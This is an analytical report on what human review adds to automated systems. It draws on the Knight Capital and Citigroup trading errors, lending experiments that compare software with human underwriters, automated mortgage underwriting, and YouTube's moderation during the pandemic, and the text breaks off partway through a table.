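The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to various markets. The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect when a customer's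 order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician forgot the eighth, and nobody checked. The new software responded to the same signal that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 customer orders carrying that signal reached the forgotten server. Power Peg started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. This led to four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning them.

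Knight's controls could not stop the orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. A separate program displayed Knight's positions, but it didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, so staff had to remember each limit and notice when a position exceeded it. A price check that applied to some orders did not cover these 212, because they had arrived before the market opened.

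Knight's staff missed an early warning and then made the problem worse. Between 8:01 am and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails about the Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started on those too. Nobody had told them when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An automatic kill switch tied to the $2 million limit would probably have stopped the trading early, although someone would still have had to deal with the shares already bought and sold.

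The SEC also concluded that a second technician could have spotted the forgotten server and prevented the episode. Having people review software updates costs much less than having them review orders, since a firm makes far fewer updates. The SEC reached this conclusion in hindsight, though, and a firm that wants this protection must review every update, including the harmless ones.

Preventing one loss as large as Knight's every four years would cover what the SEC estimated the rule would cost the entire industry. If the average firm instead spent $1 million a year, as some firms predicted they would, the rule would have to prevent three such losses every year. We can't infer from Knight's loss how many losses the rule prevents, because Knight was already subject to the rule and had failed to comply with it. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's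 *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

### Citigroup's basket order in May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a data feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used a price of minus one for the basket. The field the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

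Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. One order triggered 711 hard and soft warnings in a single window that showed only 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

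| Stage | What determined the outcome | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks | Preset limits | $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | The trader | none | $196bn |
| Transfer to the trading algorithm | Missing data and closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | Automatic controls | $163bn | about $25bn |
| Cancellation | The trader | all unsold shares | $1.4bn sold |

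Both confirmations went to the person who had made the mistake. Like users of AI agents who approve requests out of habit, that person had little reason to expect a problem. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of large UK financial firms, criticises how easily traders could click through the warnings. Automatic controls stopped over 90% of the order's value. The algorithm was also meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to intervene.

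The desk that normally monitored these trades was short-staffed because of leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts. The trader noticed the error in a separate program that showed the trading desk's overall risk, and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after trading began. By then, a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4%. The other team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the cancellation. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

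A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never introduced it in London. London got the block within 11 days of the incident, so technical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle. By the time of the error, the New York limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the intended trade, which suggests that it would rarely have interfered with ordinary work.

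### When a control stops sound orders

Enforcement cases such as these are a poor guide to the cost of false alarms, because regulators have more reason to investigate bad orders a control let through than good ones it blocked. The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice does include one false alarm, from May 2018. A client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders would have cancelled out, but each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, and the exchange rejected both.

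Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase at first. They split it in two and managed to submit one part, for two million shares, before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit had worked as the exchange intended, and Citigroup's own software should have split the orders beforehand. But blocking a harmless pair of orders led to a loss because people had to repair the trade by hand within minutes.

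A kill switch that fires by mistake can do similar damage, since it may interrupt a trade halfway through. Many trades exist to offset the risk of others, as the Citigroup basket was supposed to do in 2022. If a false alarm had stopped the intended $58 million sale, the bank would have lost $580,000 for each 1% that share prices fell before someone restarted it. It would have gained the same amount for each 1% rise, so the average cost might be small, but the bank would have taken on a risk it was trying to avoid. A market maker would lose income while the switch kept it out of the market, and its customers might face wider spreads.

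How many false alarms a firm should tolerate depends on how much they cost and how often the kill switch prevents a disaster. If the switch averted one $460 million loss every ten years, it would pay for itself as long as false alarms cost less than $46 million a year, or about $3.8 million each at one a month. These frequencies are invented, and a smaller firm would lose much less from either a false alarm or a missed disaster.

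Firms loosen controls to avoid false alarms. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. When the pandemic made prices more volatile in March 2020, the bank raised the threshold to 15%. This may have been reasonable at the time, because the lower threshold would presumably have stopped many sound orders. But Citigroup did not review the change until after the 2022 incident, in which the lower threshold would have suspended more of the faulty orders.

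### Current rules and supervisory findings

Rule 15c3-5 still governs access to US markets. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists faults that FINRA's examiners have found. Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business, or exempted certain types of order from the price checks. Others relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them, or let an exchange choose their limits. Some also lacked adequate procedures for changing a limit during the day, which should cover who approves the change and how the earlier limit is restored. The page does not report how common each fault is.

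UK rules likewise require firms to have trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes the Citigroup case as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

In FINRA's examples of good practice, people still decide on unusual orders and on changes to the limits. Hard blocks stop the most dangerous orders outright. When an order triggers a soft block, an employee follows written steps to decide whether to release it and records the reason. A supervisor later checks whether the reasons were sound. This process takes longer than clicking through a list of 711 warnings, but a firm with sensible limits should need it for only a small share of its orders.

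## Lending experiments that compare machines with human underwriters

A car buyer can usually wait a little for a loan, so the delay from human approval harms a lender much less than it would harm a share trader. Human review may do more harm by making lending decisions worse. Lenders can measure the quality of those decisions because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a US car lender that randomly assigned applications to software or human underwriters. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. But the software replaced the underwriters entirely. In another experiment, people could adjust a model's recommendations, and their adjustments improved the results for some borrowers.

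### What an underwriter decides on a car loan

Many American car buyers borrow through the dealer. In *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams explain that the dealer sends the buyer's credit application to several lenders at once. Each lender's underwriter decides whether to bid for the loan and, if so, sets an interest rate and a discount, which is the amount subtracted from the loan's face value when the lender pays the dealer. The dealer chooses the most profitable bid that the buyer will accept. The lender in the study typically competed with three to ten others.

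The dealer wants the sale to go through, but the lender takes the loss if the buyer defaults. Dealers sometimes give an underwriter extra information that helps the buyer get credit, so the underwriter has to consider why the dealer is sharing it.

Underwriters have a conflict of interest too. In a conference discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) says they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low interest rate makes a bid more likely to win, which earns the underwriter a commission, but it leaves the lender with less income to cover defaults.

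### The randomised experiment

At the end of 2012, the lender introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job. It then assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter with equal probability, without telling dealers or borrowers. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides, about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans, split almost evenly between the software and human underwriters. The data run to July 2019. The average loan was about $17,800 over 69 months, and most borrowers had poor credit.

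Both the software and the human underwriters could accept or reject an application and set the interest rate and discount. The dealer and buyer had usually already agreed on the loan's size and length. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. The software calculated each borrower's risk of default using an equation estimated from loan data.

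| | Human underwriters | Software | Difference in percentage points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the amount invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | +2.7 | +10.2% |
| Default rate | 23.7% | 22.1% | −1.6 | −6.8% |
| Interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% | +0.4 | +2.4% |

The 10.2% and 6.8% are therefore relative differences. The software's loans had about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000. Profit here means the present value of the borrower's payments and any money recovered after a default, minus what the lender paid for the loan. The lender paid roughly $17,100 for an average loan, so its profit was about $460 higher per loan with the software.

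This measure leaves out underwriters' pay, so the $460 reflects only the difference in decisions. It is more than ten times the average commission, but commissions understate the cost of labour because underwriters also spent time on the applications that never became loans, about 13 in every 14.

Higher interest rates explain only part of the gain. A borrower who made every payment on an average loan would pay about $4.40 more a month at the software's rate, or roughly $300 in total before discounting. Many borrowers defaulted or repaid early, so the average gain from higher rates was smaller. The software's loans also had fewer defaults, and the lender recovered slightly more from selling the cars of borrowers who did default.

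About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues used a model trained on the lender's earlier loans to forecast the remaining payments. The result does not depend on these forecasts, because the software's profit was 2.5 points higher among the roughly 18,900 loans whose original term had ended.

The simple average default rates are 24.5% for human underwriters and 21.3% for the software, a gap twice as large as the one in the table. The gap is probably larger because the lender sent more applications to the software towards the end, and newer loans had had less time to default. Jansen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing loans made in the same month.

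Default rates for the software and the human underwriters did not reliably differ in the first 18 months, but after three years the software's rate was 1.7 points lower. A one-year trial would have suggested that software and people were equally good at avoiding defaults. The 2020 draft also found that the lender paid for the software's loans about half a day sooner, out of nearly 12 days between sale and payment.

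### How far randomisation settles the matter

The lender randomised applications, but Jansen and colleagues could compare only the loans that resulted, and the two groups of borrowers differed. About 53% of those with loans from human underwriters had a past bankruptcy, compared with 34% of those with loans from the software. The software's extra profit therefore reflects both which borrowers got loans and the price each one paid. Both matter to a lender deciding whether to replace its underwriters, but the result doesn't show how the software and a person would have priced the same loan. In the online appendix, Jansen and colleagues report that the software's advantage was still 2.4 points after they controlled for the recorded features of the borrower, car and loan.

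The software and the human underwriters ended up with similar numbers of loans, so the software's higher rates don't seem to have lost the lender much business. But the software may have accepted more applications and won a smaller share of its bids.

Indarte wanted more evidence that the assignment was random, ideally from the characteristics of rejected applicants. The appendix checks this indirectly, using the loans that went through. The racial make-up of the area around a dealership should not affect a random assignment, and it barely predicted whether a loan had come from the software. This supports random assignment but can't rule out differences among the rejected applications.

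### Where the software did better

The software's advantage was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high debt payments relative to their income. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds on each measure and gives the software's extra profit in percentage points:

| | High debt payments | Medium | Low debt payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
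| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the article's abstract, humans and software performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. The table only partly supports this, because the software still earned 2.6 points more on borrowers with high scores and low debt payments. These borrowers were low-risk only by this lender's standards, since the average credit score in the study was below 530 on a scale that runs to 850.

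Jansen and colleagues measure a loan's complexity by the size of the error they would expect when predicting whether it will default. The software's advantage grew with complexity even after they accounted for the likelihood of default. They suggest that people struggle to weigh many facts about a borrower at once.

Pay may also have influenced the human underwriters' decisions. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate. On a car worth $14,000, a $17,500 loan would be just within the limit, while a $17,600 loan would need an exception. The two loans are almost equally risky, but an underwriter can offer a more competitive rate on the smaller one.

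In the 2020 draft, human underwriters were 6.4 times as likely as the software to accept loans just below the limit. In the later analysis, the software's profit advantage was 7.5 points on these loans and 2.3 points on other loans close to the limit. Its default rate within three years was about eight points lower. The human underwriters had charged these borrowers unusually low rates, although many had been bankrupt before. The underwriters seem to have used the rule to win risky loans at attractive prices. Jansen and colleagues found no sign that the underwriters had inflated the cars' values to get under the limit.

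### Ability, pay and pricing rules

Indarte points out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate. If so, the software's advantage on them would be further evidence of bad incentives rather than of limited human ability. One could check whether underwriters cluster below the 125% limit more often on complex loans. Indarte also suggests testing whether people outperform the software at maximising their own pay.

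The answer affects what it would cost to keep people in the process. If commissions caused most of the loss, the lender could keep its underwriters and change how it pays them, but that would help much less if they couldn't process the information. The risk tiers may also have contributed, since an underwriter who has to charge everyone in a tier the same rate can't price each borrower's risk precisely. The experiment compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the 10.2% came from each cause.

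The result also comes from one lender, while its competitors went on bidding as before. Indarte asks whether competition would erode the gains if many lenders adopted such software. It might, because lenders could offer better terms to win the same loans. A lender that kept its old process could then do even worse than the experiment suggests, because competitors with better risk estimates would win the creditworthy borrowers and leave it with the riskier ones.

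### Lenders who could adjust a model's recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a different arrangement with suppliers that let business customers pay later. These suppliers are lenders too, since they take the loss if a customer doesn't pay. The suppliers used Credit2B, a service whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers to assess.

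On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers gained a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. They received instructions to use it to add their own expertise and private information. The other half still saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers without the slider did not always follow the model's recommendation. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers extended differed from it by an average of 62%, although many followed it closely. The slider made deviations easier to justify because it changed the figure in the Credit2B report itself, which many firms required as part of their approval process. Costello and colleagues compared more human discretion with less, and say explicitly that they did not set out to test people against machines.

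After the change, deviations from the model increased 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, often for customers with lower scores, but their total credit didn't grow measurably more than the other group's. Their payment defaults fell 13% more. A default here meant a bill up to 30 days late, so the figure isn't comparable with car loan defaults. Suppliers with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

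The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little public information. The extra discretion made no reliable difference for listed companies or for private companies with accounts.

Costello and colleagues think it helped because suppliers have information about their customers that a credit model lacks. A supplier may visit a customer's premises or hear about its planned orders. One customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit they later changed most, which fits this explanation.

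When many suppliers competed for a customer, those given discretion through the slider had worse payment results. They may have accepted the risk to win sales, since their orders grew 68% more than the other group's. That figure is hard to reconcile with unchanged total credit, and it relies partly on customers' projections. Still, a supplier may reasonably accept some late payments in exchange for more business, a benefit that a model trained only to predict late payment doesn't take into account.

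The experiment measured payment for only two months after December 2018, and differences in default can take a long time to appear, as they did with the car loans. Costello and colleagues also didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which increases the risk of chance findings. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Replacing a decision or reviewing it

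The two experiments appear to disagree about human judgement, but they measured different changes:

effect of replacing people = profit with software alone − profit with people alone

effect of adding review = profit with software and reviewers − profit with software alone

Jansen and colleagues estimated the first, but a lender cannot infer the second from it. Costello and colleagues came closer to estimating the second, although both groups in their experiment already used some discretion.

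Suppose software makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 loan applications, and an underwriter working alone would make 150. The underwriter now reviews the software's decisions and overturns 50 of them. If 30 of those were mistakes, the total falls to 90, because the underwriter corrects 30 errors and introduces 20. If only 20 were mistakes, the total rises to 110. When all errors cost the same, review reduces losses as long as more than half of the reversals are right, even if the reviewer is worse than the software overall. The lender still has to subtract the reviewer's pay and the cost of delay from those savings.

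A reviewer who approves everything adds those costs without preventing any losses. One who ignores the software and decides each case independently returns the lender to the human process, which produced 2.7 points less profit at the car lender. Using the 10.2% as the cost of human review would therefore assume that reviewers gain nothing from seeing the software's decision.

The results also suggest that the common practice of sending difficult cases to people doesn't always help. At the car lender, human underwriters did worst with the riskiest borrowers. If the lender had left 10% of its loans to underwriters, all from the group with low scores and high debt payments, and automated the rest, average profit across all loans would have been about half a point lower than with full automation. The suppliers' discretion, by contrast, was most useful when the model had little information. People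 may therefore add more when they know something the software doesn't than when they weigh the same long list of facts.

Slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a study of a Chinese lender to small businesses, show that people made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have decided with the help of AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) find in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the officers add more to profit when they use soft information, such as a borrower's explanation for a cash shortage, and less when their interests conflict with the lender's. Comparing profits across the three periods would be less informative because the Chinese economy also changed over those years.

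In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

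## Mortgage processing with and without manual underwriting

The car lender's software shortened the wait for payment by about half a day. An American mortgage took more than seven weeks to process on average between 2010 and 2016, so replacing the underwriter could in principle save a mortgage lender much more time. The best estimate of the saving, from the 1990s, is about two days per completed loan. Manual work causes longer delays when applications surge. But underwriters may prevent losses when the economy changes so abruptly that past data no longer predict who will repay.

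### From application to closing

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) divides the mortgage process into three stages. The buyer first applies for a pre-approval letter, which doesn't bind the lender but helps when making an offer on a house. Once the buyer and seller agree on a price, the lender verifies the buyer's documents and underwrites the loan, which takes from a day or two to several weeks. At closing, the money and the deed change hands. A purchase also requires someone local to appraise the house.

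| Step | Effect of automated underwriting | Online lenders around 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Application and pre-approval | Little change | Largely automated |
| Checking income, savings and debts | Little change | Partly automated |
| Appraisal | None | None |
| Decision on the loan | Software replaces the underwriter if it approves the loan | Partly automated |
| Closing | None | Digital at a few lenders |

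Automated underwriting therefore removes one human decision point, and only for the loans that the software approves.

### What the 1990s systems saved

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and many lenders follow their rules even for loans they keep. In the early 1990s, human underwriters applied most of these rules. Both companies then developed software to apply them, and lenders began testing it in 1994. Fannie Mae's system was called Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac's was called Loan Prospector. For most applications, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a person had to underwrite any loan marked "caution".

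*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares how processing times for home-purchase loans changed between 1992 and 1997 at early users of automated underwriting and at similar lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used news reports to identify nine early users of Loan Prospector and 17 of Desktop Underwriter, and matched each with three lenders of similar size and business. They measured processing times with confidential federal records that show when lenders received each application and when they closed or denied the loan.

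| Reduction in processing time | Desktop Underwriter | Loan Prospector |
|---|---|---|
| Completed loans | 2.2 days | 2.0 days |
| Denied applications | 7.3 days | 13.4 days |
| Both together | 2.3 days | 3.3 days |

They found no reliable reduction for completed refinancings, in which a homeowner replaces an existing mortgage with a new one.

The March 2024 draft, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, estimated the time saved at about a week for both completed and denied applications. The December 2025 revision supports a saving of that size only for denials. Such a large change between drafts is a reason for caution. The choice of lenders is another, because those that volunteered to test new software may have been improving in other ways that matching by size and business doesn't capture.

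Denials probably sped up more because a denial ends the process, while an approved buyer still has to wait for the other steps before closing. Suppose an appraisal takes 12 days and manual underwriting takes five, and both start on the same day. Software that underwrites the loan in minutes saves no time, because the lender still has to wait for the appraisal. If underwriting can start only after the appraisal arrives, the software saves all five days, unless the buyer and seller have already agreed on a later closing date. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that the automated task is only a modest part of the work and time needed to close a loan.

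Recent loans are a poor basis for measuring how much time automated underwriting saves. In 2018 and 2019, applications that went through an automated system took 4.3 days longer on average than those that did not. One possible reason is that lenders reject hopeless applications without using the software. Among completed loans, those the software approved closed 3.6 days faster than loans underwritten without it, and those it did not approve took 6.1 days longer to close. The gap of nearly ten days between approved and unapproved loans may partly reflect the additional human review, but the software also withholds approval from more difficult applications, so review alone probably adds less time than that.

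The early systems did not clearly save money either. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and one lender said the fees appeared to cancel out any savings. Less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. Use rose quickly once falling interest rates led many homeowners to refinance, because lenders had needed to hire many underwriters during earlier booms.

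Automation also made it easier to change the lending rules. Desktop Underwriter initially applied Fannie Mae's existing rules, but Loan Prospector used new ones based on statistics about past defaults. It accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took up 72% of their income, while manual guidelines usually set the limit at 36%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that by 2000, house prices had risen an additional 3.9% in areas where early Loan Prospector users had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. An earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found no effect on prices. If Johnson and Tzur-Ilan are right, the new rules mattered much more than the two days saved.

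### Lenders that moved the application online

Fuster and colleagues studied lenders that had automated more of the process. They tried to apply for a mortgage at 135 large non-bank lenders and classified as FinTech (financial technology) those that gave pre-approvals entirely online. FinTech lenders' software can read bank statements and tax returns directly and flag missing or inconsistent documents. Their share of US mortgage lending grew from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016.

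Fuster and colleagues used records of nearly all US mortgages to compare similar loans from the same neighbourhood and month. FinTech lenders completed purchase loans 7.5 to 9.4 days faster than other lenders and refinancings 9.3 to 14.6 days faster, depending on the statistical controls. The average processing time was 51 or 52 days, so FinTech lenders were roughly 20% faster, which is also the figure in the published article (Fuster et al., 2019).

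Borrowers who submit their paperwork promptly might prefer FinTech lenders, which would make those lenders look faster than they are. If so, traditional lenders should have become slower with the types of borrower most likely to switch. Fuster and colleagues found that this could explain less than one day of the difference in processing time. FinTech lenders had also gained the most business in places where processing was already slow.

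The 20% time saving seems to come largely from how lenders collect and check information. It doesn't measure the delay from having a human underwriter, because FinTech lenders still employed underwriters. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan add that most of the traditional lenders in the comparison probably used automated underwriting too.

Faster processing did not lead to more defaults. Fuster and colleagues found that among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that mainly serves riskier borrowers, FinTech loans were about 35% less likely to default than other lenders' loans, or about 25% after adjusting for credit scores. Some of this difference may arise because FinTech lenders attract safer borrowers rather than because they screen better.

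FinTech lenders also coped better with surges in demand. When applications doubled nationwide, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at FinTech lenders. FinTech lenders' denial rates fell relative to other lenders' at these times, so rejecting more applicants does not explain their smaller delays. The delay depends on how much labour is available, as in any queue near full capacity. Lenders told Fuster and colleagues that centralized offices made it easier to train new staff and adjust staffing levels.

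### More recent processing times

In a Mortgage Bankers Association survey of lenders, loans arranged through brokers took an average of 33.8 days from application to closing in the first quarter of 2025, down from 42.5 days in the third quarter of 2021, according to MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week*. The association suggests that better software for checking borrowers' finances, valuing houses or making decisions may have helped. But demand for mortgages was much higher in 2021, and judging by the results from Fuster and colleagues, lower demand alone would probably have shortened the wait. The survey covers only part of the market, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier average of 52 days.

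Processing times differed less between lenders than one might expect. The fastest fifth of lenders took 30.6 days or less, and the slowest fifth took 36 days or more. Switching from a lender that takes 36 days to one that takes 30.6 would save a borrower about five days.

The FinTech lenders that Fuster and colleagues studied were all non-banks, a group that has continued to grow. Independent mortgage banks, which don't take deposits, made 57.8% of mortgage loans in 2025, according to MBA Newslink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery*. That figure doesn't separate out the lenders that process applications online.

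Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector for about two-thirds of the mortgages made in 2023. Some lenders use other software, so people didn't necessarily underwrite the remaining third by hand. People may also have reviewed some of the loans in the other two-thirds after the software didn't approve them.

### Car loans during the pandemic

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tests whether human underwriters do better than software after an unexpected shock, using US car loans made before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Car lenders usually let software approve or reject the clear cases and send the rest to a credit analyst. Lenders that sell bonds backed by their loans must publish data showing whether software or a person approved each loan.

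Lenders choose which applications people review, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which the share of automated decisions jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers just above and below these cutoffs were similar in income and other characteristics, but software approved more of the loans above them. Khoei compared 179,968 loans made between 2018 and 2022 to borrowers whose credit scores were within 20 points of a cutoff.

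Before the pandemic, default rates on automated loans and analysts' loans did not reliably differ. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to the rate on analysts' loans by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

These effects are surprisingly large, given that only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. With Khoei's statistical controls, crossing a line after the pandemic began moved only about 5.5 loans in every hundred from analysts to software. The method attributes the entire change in defaults at the line to those few loans:

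effect of automation = change in default rate at the line / change in automated share

The 14.3-point effect is therefore a change of only about 0.8 points among all borrowers at the line, divided by 0.055. If anything else about the loans changed at the line during the pandemic, dividing by 0.055 would magnify its effect about 18 times.

Khoei compared lenders and found smaller effects. Default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 1.2 percentage points within one year, 1.9 within two and 2.6 within three, relative to lenders that also used analysts. The average three-year default rate in this larger sample was 4.7%. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. These estimates don't depend on a few loans near a cutoff, but the two groups of lenders may also have differed in other parts of their response to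 the pandemic.

Khoei argues that analysts recognized that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and anticipated layoffs in the industries worst affected. The loan data don't include analysts' reasoning, but analysts made smaller loans with shorter terms than the software. Automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may itself have caused some defaults. The difference in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

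The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* reported that software had outperformed analysts before the pandemic and that loan terms had not changed during it. The September version reports no reliable difference between software and analysts before the pandemic and finds that loan terms did change. Both versions find that software did worse after the pandemic began, so this result is better supported than the explanation for it.

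### Underwriters as insurance

A lender could keep underwriters as insurance against such shocks even if they did no better than software in ordinary years. It would have to pay them in those years too, because experienced underwriters are hard to hire once a crisis has begun. During the pandemic, fully automated lenders had no analysts to turn to, and lenders with both methods reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes the small reduction to the analysts' limited capacity and the time needed to train new ones.

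Khoei's comparison between lenders allows a rough estimate of what this insurance is worth. Suppose a lender loses 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults. On the average loan of $31,281, a 2.6 percentage point increase in the default rate costs about $325 per loan made. If a shock affects one year's loans in every ten, the insurance is worth an average of about $33 per loan. That would pay an underwriter who costs $40 an hour for about 50 minutes of work on each loan. The loss rate, wage and frequency of shocks are assumptions, and a shock every 20 years would halve the value.

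Lenders may be willing to pay even less, because they can pass some of the losses on to borrowers. Khoei found that interest rates at fully automated lenders rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to rates at other lenders. On the average loan, the increase would bring in about $390 if the borrower made every payment, which is more than the estimated loss.

Keeping underwriters as insurance against bad years is a bad deal if they do much worse than software in ordinary years. In the randomised car-loan experiment, human decisions earned about $460 less per loan than the software's. If there were nine ordinary years for every bad one, underwriters like these would have to save more than $4,100 per loan in the bad year to break even, before counting their pay. They also did worst with risky borrowers, the group with which analysts seem to have helped most in the pandemic. However, the car lender's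 customers had much lower credit scores than Khoei's borrowers, so the $460 figure may not apply to other lenders.

It might be cheaper for people to tighten the software's limits during a crisis. A manager could cap the size and length of new loans without waiting for the repayment data needed to retrain a model. Khoei believes major changes to lending rules typically require regulatory approval, which could delay the caps too. Caps would also restrict borrowers with safe jobs, whom an analyst might have identified.

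Some of the benefit of human underwriting may go to people other than the lender. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when lenders in both places adopted the same underwriting system. A change in the system's rules reaches all its users at once, and so would a mistake. Underwriters who use their own judgement are less likely to all make the same mistake, which makes the housing market safer, but an individual lender has little reason to pay for that added safety.

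## Content moderation when human reviewers are withdrawn

In March 2020, during the pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let its software remove videos without them. The next quarter, it removed about twice as many videos as in the previous quarter and reinstated about four times as many after appeals. Wrong removals almost certainly increased, but it is much harder to say how many the reviewers would have prevented, because YouTube also chose to remove more borderline videos.

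### From flag to appeal

YouTube's software scans a video as soon as someone tries to publish it. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the software removes spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected. A classifier, a program that estimates whether a video breaks the rules, flags other suspicious videos and usually sends them to a human reviewer. The reviewer can remove the video, restrict it (to adults, for example) or leave it alone. Users can also flag videos, but YouTube acts on those flags only after a person has looked at the video.

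Unlike a mortgage, which waits for approval, a video that a user has flagged stays online until a reviewer decides, so a slow decision mostly harms viewers. Reviewers mainly prevent wrong removals. YouTube said in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its reviewers cleared millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter.

The uploader can appeal a removal within 30 days. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision then upholds or reverses it. YouTube issues a warning for the first violation and strikes for later ones, and it closes a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days.

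Statistics on automatic flagging are easy to misread as counts of automatic removal. Software flagged 5.3 million YouTube videos in late 2019, but by Google's account, a person made the removal decision for many of them. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* describes them all as removed without any human involvement.

### YouTube in spring 2020

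With fewer reviewers, YouTube let its software remove many videos without human review. It could have limited flags to the number of videos the remaining staff could check, which would have kept removals accurate but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020) give the appeal figures for the first half of 2020. TheWrap puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million and Tubefilter (2020) puts them at 6.1 million, but the difference has little effect on the percentages. The last row comes from a later edition of Google's report.

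| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as share of appeals | Reinstated, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
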